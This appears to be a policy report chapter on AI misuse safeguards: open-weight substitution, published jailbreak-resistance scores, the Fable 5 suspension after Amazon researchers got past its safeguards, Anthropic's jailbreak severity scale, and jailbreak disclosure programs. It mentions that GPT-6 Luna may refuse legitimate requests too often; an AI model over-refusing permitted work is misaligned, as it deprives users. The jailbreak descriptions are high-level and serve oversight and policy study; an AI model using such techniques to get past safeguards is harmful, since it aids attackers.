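Refusing a harmful request does little good if the attacker can get equally useful help from another model. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for Grok would cost $58, which suggests that attackers can easily use some closed models in place of better-protected ones. Open-weight models may be even easier to use this way.

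Reflection AI compared Beam with 12 other open models. All 13 scored between 48% and 61% on the test of practical knowledge about dangerous pathogens, above the reference score of 31% for human experts. In the 2025 computer study, novices using the leading closed models scored 41% on an earlier version of that test. The versions differ, but much of the knowledge that helped those novices is probably now in models that anyone can download.

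Many of these models seldom refuse high-risk biology requests. The researchers sent each model 398 such requests, phrased plainly and without a jailbreak. Muse Glimmer refused 77% of them, Beam 65% and GPT-OSS-120B 61%. None of the other ten refused more than 36%. These figures apply only to the models as released, not to altered copies with the refusals removed. A user who is refused might therefore get an answer by downloading a different model or an altered copy, without any jailbreaking skill.

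Safeguards on the best models can still be useful when open-weight models are available. Suppose 1,000 people without expertise want help with the same attack, and 5% would succeed with the best model and 3% with an open-weight model. If the best model's safeguards stop everyone, and they all use the open-weight model instead, 30 people succeed rather than 50.

| What happens | Successful attackers |
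|---|---|
| No safeguards on the best model | 50 |
| Safeguards, and everyone switches to the open-weight model | 30 |
| Safeguards, and half give up instead of switching | 15 |
| Safeguards, everyone switches, and the open-weight model is just as good | 50 |

The value of the safeguards depends on how many people give up and how much worse the substitute is for those who don't. Nobody seems to have measured how many give up, and most of them would not appear in Talos's logs.

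Switching can take some effort. Beam has 501 billion parameters, so even compressed to half a byte each, they would need about 250 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. GPT-OSS-120B would need about 60 gigabytes, which would fit on a very well-equipped desktop. The clerk would probably use a website that runs the model for him. That takes a few minutes, which might deter someone acting on impulse but not someone who has been planning for weeks.

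If an attacker is refused by one chatbot and turns to another hosted service, that service may keep an account, a payment record and a log of the conversation, and its operator may add filters. If he runs a model on his own computer instead, it sends nothing to anyone. Either way, the company that first refused him still has a record of what he asked. If it recognises a serious threat and tells the police, the refusal can be useful even when he gets his answer elsewhere.

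Having to use a less capable model hinders novices more than experts, who can correct its mistakes. The laboratory trial showed that novices may not notice them. Strong safeguards therefore protect most against novices attempting things that only the best models can explain reliably or do by themselves. This protection is temporary because open-weight models keep improving.

The 2025 computer study raises the concern that refusals encourage switching, because a determined user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. It suggests that plausible but wrong answers might deter attackers better. Such answers could waste a lot of a novice's time, but they would do the same to an honest biologist whom a classifier had mistaken for an attacker, and she would have no way of knowing. A visible refusal at least lets her appeal or apply for access.

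Substitution also affects how developers judge their own releases. Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as limited partly because comparable open models already existed, and Anthropic made a similar argument when weaker models could find the same software flaws as a jailbroken Fable 5. This is reasonable for a single release, since one more model of the same ability adds little. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If each new open-weight model is slightly more capable than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its model made little difference, even though the help available to a novice grows a great deal over many releases.

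## What developers disclose about the remaining risk

When a developer concludes that a new model adds little danger, it relies mostly on tests it ran or arranged itself. Anthropic and OpenAI publish many of the results in their system cards. The public most needs to know the residual risk, the risk of misuse that remains with all safeguards working as deployed. The published scores measure only part of it, because many tests cover a single safeguard or count only certain kinds of failure.

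### Scores from OpenAI's own tests

For its GPT-6 models, OpenAI publishes the share of prepared jailbreak attempts that each model withstood without the production classifiers.

| Requests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

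The two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, did clearly worse than Astra. OpenAI reported their results in an appendix that it added when it released the two models, nearly three weeks after Astra. Anyone who judges the whole family by Astra's scores will overestimate the cheaper models. OpenAI also warns that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing too many requests, including legitimate ones, which could be why it beat GPT-6 Sol in cybersecurity.

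OpenAI searched for new jailbreaks and found some that got Astra to help develop exploits. It added mitigations and kept testing them, but it doesn't say how many jailbreaks it found or how long they took to find. In its *Safety overview* (2026), a short public summary, OpenAI calls Astra significantly more robust than its predecessor but leaves out the scores and the new jailbreaks.

Four private organisations attacked Astra too, and OpenAI reports that none found a jailbreak that met its criteria. A jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid and leave the model able to do the work. These criteria are sensible for finding the worst failures, but they may exclude a narrow jailbreak that produces one bad answer, which may be all that someone who wants a single password stealer needs.

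SecureBio's results for Astra, which OpenAI includes in the card, are less favorable. With safeguards on, the system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in six still got some kind of answer, but SecureBio had noted in its earlier assessment that such answers vary a lot in how risky they are, so this isn't the rate of dangerous answers. The system also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

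OpenAI's leaders approved the launch based on an internal safeguards report, which the card only summarizes. OpenAI withholds some details because they could help attackers. That is a good reason to keep a classifier's weak points secret, but outsiders can't tell whether everything OpenAI withheld could help attackers.

### Failures found just before release

Outsiders can find jailbreaks even after a developer has searched for them at length. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on high-end chips to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. AISI's experts still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, according to a summary of OpenAI's disclosures by the security company Penligent. The jailbreaks worked on long hacking tasks and didn't seem to make the model worse at them. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks and released the model, although AISI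 expected further red-teaming to uncover similar ones.

OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this. It has fixed some known weaknesses, but the tester expects to find more, so the public cannot conclude that few remain.

Resistance to jailbreaks can also get worse between versions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that OpenAI had seen the models' jailbreak resistance decline and adjusted their refusals for high-risk requests, but this only partly solved the problem.

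SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a related failure in an early version of the model, which rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening when the biology classifiers were off. SecureBio received access on 26 October and gave OpenAI its first findings four days later. On 6 November, OpenAI supplied an updated version, which refused every request in the test. Versions with all the production safeguards had refused throughout.

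Layered defence worked as intended in this case, because the other safeguards made up for the model's weak refusals. The case also shows why developers should publish results for each layer separately. A test of the complete product would have revealed no problem, and OpenAI might have released a model that relied almost entirely on its classifiers for this kind of request. The perfect score after the fix is weaker evidence, because OpenAI knew by then which test the model had failed.

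OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after GPT-6.2's card, describes safeguards for research, for use inside the company and for public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. These measures protect against a model that acts on its own. Only the safeguards for public release apply when a customer asks ChatGPT for malware.

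### Anthropic, Google and xAI

Anthropic matches its safeguards to how dangerous it thinks each model is. Its cheaper Sonnet 5 is much less capable at hacking than Mythos 5, so Anthropic gave it safeguards similar to those of the older Opus models. This is reasonable for attacks that only the strongest model can carry out, but a novice attacker who wants a simple program may get it just as well from a weaker model, which has weaker safeguards.

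For Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed both partial successes and failures by outside testers. Those results give more information about the complete system than OpenAI's table does, but they come from a handful of testers with different methods and time limits, so they don't yield a rate comparable to OpenAI's.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists Google and xAI, now called SpaceXAI, among nine developers whose policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stricter protection. METR found that xAI relied on benchmark scores more heavily than most. Google also reserves its most capable cybersecurity model for vetted defenders, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. But a policy doesn't guarantee strong safeguards. FAR.AI found Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok far easier to jailbreak than the leading models from Anthropic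 and OpenAI.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has outside experts grade how well companies assess their risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that in summer 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. A C+ means, among other things, that a company's assessments had "little external input". The grades are for how a company assesses risks of all kinds, which may be why Google DeepMind got the same grade as two companies whose models were much harder to break.

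### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government stopped relying on a developer's assurances and intervened. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which draws largely on unnamed sources, the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and officials hadn't objected.

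On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards. Axios's sources believed the researchers had reached parts of the underlying Mythos model that threatened national security. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived imposing export controls that covered every foreign national, including people in allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. By about 10 p.m. Fable was offline for everyone.

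The government seems to have worried mainly about what Mythos could do if its safeguards failed. An official told Axios that the administration didn't see other models as national security threats because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. The official said the government needed to make sure its own defences were ready before anyone released a model at that level. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the company could have avoided the controls by fixing the problem or pausing access.

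Anthropic replied that evening that it had received only verbal evidence. As it understood the technique, someone asked Fable to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration that showed a few minor flaws, which were all already known. It later found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could do everything in Amazon's report.

These comparisons are good evidence that Amazon's researchers hadn't obtained anything special, but weaker evidence about what the technique could have obtained. If it had got Fable to find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, the government's alarm would have been much easier to justify. Anthropic says the technique reached only the safety margin and exposed no such ability. To check that, an outsider would need to try the technique on much harder code, with access to Fable and to weaker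 models for comparison.

Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents, because the researchers had asked what defenders would normally ask. Moussouris built Microsoft's first bug bounty and is well qualified to judge this, but Anthropic chose to show her the report, and she did not test the model.

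The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tried the versions from before and after the ban and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's testers thought highly of the safeguards that the White House had found alarming.

The White House had always presented the ban as temporary. Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* quotes David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, as hoping that Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable returned the next day under what CyberScoop describes as an agreement with the Commerce Department on new safeguards.

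Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to warn it promptly about significant jailbreaks. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. One person had already told Axios that the episode amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce.

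Anthropic's technical fix was a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. As Tom's Hardware points out, the classifier targets the request and leaves Fable's ability to find the flaws unchanged. That block rate also doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a variation on the technique.

Anthropic sends requests blocked by its new classifier to Opus 4.8, a weaker model that had found the same flaws and written the same exploit in the company's own tests. Someone whom the classifier stops might therefore still get much the same answer. The classifier probably did more to end the dispute than to keep information from attackers.

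### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic thinks the government and the industry need a common way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. Soon after the ban ended, Anthropic published a draft called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Testers score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
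| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | It gives expert-level help with severe consequences |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The sum of the scores gives one of five levels: CJS-0 (none), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, a critical jailbreak is 125 times (5³) as serious as a low one. Anthropic may raise a level at its discretion, for instance when it sees no quick fix, but may not lower it.

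Capability gain matters more than the other axes because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy and public the jailbreak is.

In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that gets a model to find the flaw rates zero for severity today, but would have rated higher in December 2021.

By the same reasoning, Amazon's jailbreak would probably be CJS-0, since weaker models could do everything in the report. That seems a fair description of what the jailbreak added. A rating therefore also depends on which tools the testers compare against and when. Other companies' AI models count as existing tools, so a rival's badly protected model could lower the rating of a jailbreak on a well-protected one. Testers would need to publish the comparison date and the list of tools with each rating so that others could check it.

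### A jailbreak that helps only beginners

To score high on capability gain, a jailbreak should be useful to experts "and not only novices". This criterion makes sense if the main fear is a skilled group attacking a power grid, but it may undervalue a jailbreak that gives many unskilled people an ability that professionals already have.

Suppose that one jailbreak is hard to find and helps 20 experts, while another is public and helps 10,000 beginners.

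| | Expert jailbreak | Beginner jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| People who use it | 20 | 10,000 |
| Chance that each succeeds without it | 50% | 0.1% |
| Chance that each succeeds with it | 60% | 1.1% |
| Extra successful attacks | 2 | 100 |

With these invented numbers, the beginner jailbreak does more total harm unless an expert's attack does at least 50 times as much damage as a beginner's. A factor of 50 is quite believable when comparing an attack on a bank's payment system with a few stolen passwords, but not when comparing two ransomware attacks on companies of similar size. The emphasis on experts therefore suits catastrophic attacks much better than ordinary crime.

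The other three axes help to correct for this. A public jailbreak that works on the first try scores high on discoverability and ease, and also on breadth if it works on many tasks. It could therefore reach a serious level even with a small capability gain. But if testers round that gain down to zero, none of the other scores count.

This could easily happen with the warehouse clerk's ransomware. Criminals already sell such programs, so testers could decide that a chatbot able to write one adds nothing to existing tools. But the clerk doesn't know where to buy one or how to use it, so the chatbot might help him a lot. The same could apply to the British ransomware seller, who in Anthropic's view couldn't have built the software without Claude.

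A low rating would affect how urgently Anthropic fixes a ransomware jailbreak, though its classifiers are supposed to block ransomware whatever the rating. Anthropic promises to start rolling out preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity, but it makes no such promise for those rated CJS-0. It could use its discretion to raise the level, but it doesn't explain whether that applies once a zero has ended the scoring. A simple improvement would be to score the gain for experts and for novices separately and use the higher score.

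### Testers with inside access

Government institutes are probably the strongest outside check currently. AISI can break systems that withstood other testers, and developers have published some of the AISI findings that are most embarrassing to them. CAISI has access to Anthropic's models before release. But a government can have its own reasons to praise or criticise a company, and the public knows CAISI's verdict on Fable 5 mainly because Anthropic reported it.

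Private evaluators often depend on the developer's permission. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it had access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version without the usual safeguards, neither of which ordinary users can get. METR states at the top of its report that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI removed anything. METR was also measuring how well the model performs software tasks, not how well it resists misuse.

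Both companies have since given some evaluators more independence. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access much like employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. They will examine the company's safeguards, its monitoring and its models' alignment. They can publish independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. The arrangement also includes rules for settling disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest.

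Embedded assessors could answer questions that no outsider can, such as how many jailbreaks OpenAI's searches found in Astra or whether a filter is switched on everywhere. It's too early to know whether they will. Misuse is only part of what they have to cover, and each has agreed its scope with the company.

### Reporting a jailbreak from outside

Independent researchers can test only what the public can use, and their testing may break a developer's terms of use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that someone who gets past the safeguards often has no good way to tell the developer.

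| Developer and subject | How to report | What the researcher may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Unpaid program open to anyone | Findings, once Anthropic agrees on the timing |
| Anthropic, weapons of mass destruction | Bug bounty, by acceptance only | Nothing without Anthropic's consent |
| OpenAI, weapons of mass destruction | Bug bounty, by acceptance only | Nothing, under a non-disclosure agreement |
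| Google | Feedback button or legal complaint form | No agreed process |
| SpaceXAI | An email address | No agreed process |

Google argues that a disclosure program is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across many fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. Google's feedback button also has no space for a researcher to explain how a jailbreak works.

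In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to SpaceXAI's address to report a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. One case doesn't show how the company treats every report, but one this serious deserved an answer.

The bug bounties have produced few public results. One exception is Anthropic's public bounty before Fable 5's launch, in which participants found two narrow jailbreaks. OpenAI's biology bounty requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) covering all prompts, answers and findings. This may deter some researchers. One wrote on the forum Hacker News that the subject interested them but that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask".

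There is a strong case for keeping a jailbreak secret until the developer has fixed it, because publishing it sooner would give the method to people who could never have found it themselves. After the fix, that reason mostly disappears, but permanent secrecy still keeps governments, customers and other developers from learning how serious the failure was. Researchers may not even know whether they can warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

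Developers also grade the reports they receive, and they like to publicize that their models withstood testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that a written record of a known danger could help people who later sue the company. Developers therefore have reasons to play down a finding or not to reply, though this doesn't prove that any company has done so.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading rules, accept reports all year and let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix. As a later step, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive jailbreaks, grade them, warn every affected company and publish how long fixes take. Software security has had something similar since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center began handling reports of flaws. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports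 about AI systems into the same process.

A clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks that many attackers would like to steal, so it would need very good security. It would also depend on developers to act on what it sends them. But it could give the public an independent count of serious jailbreaks for each company, which no system card provides.
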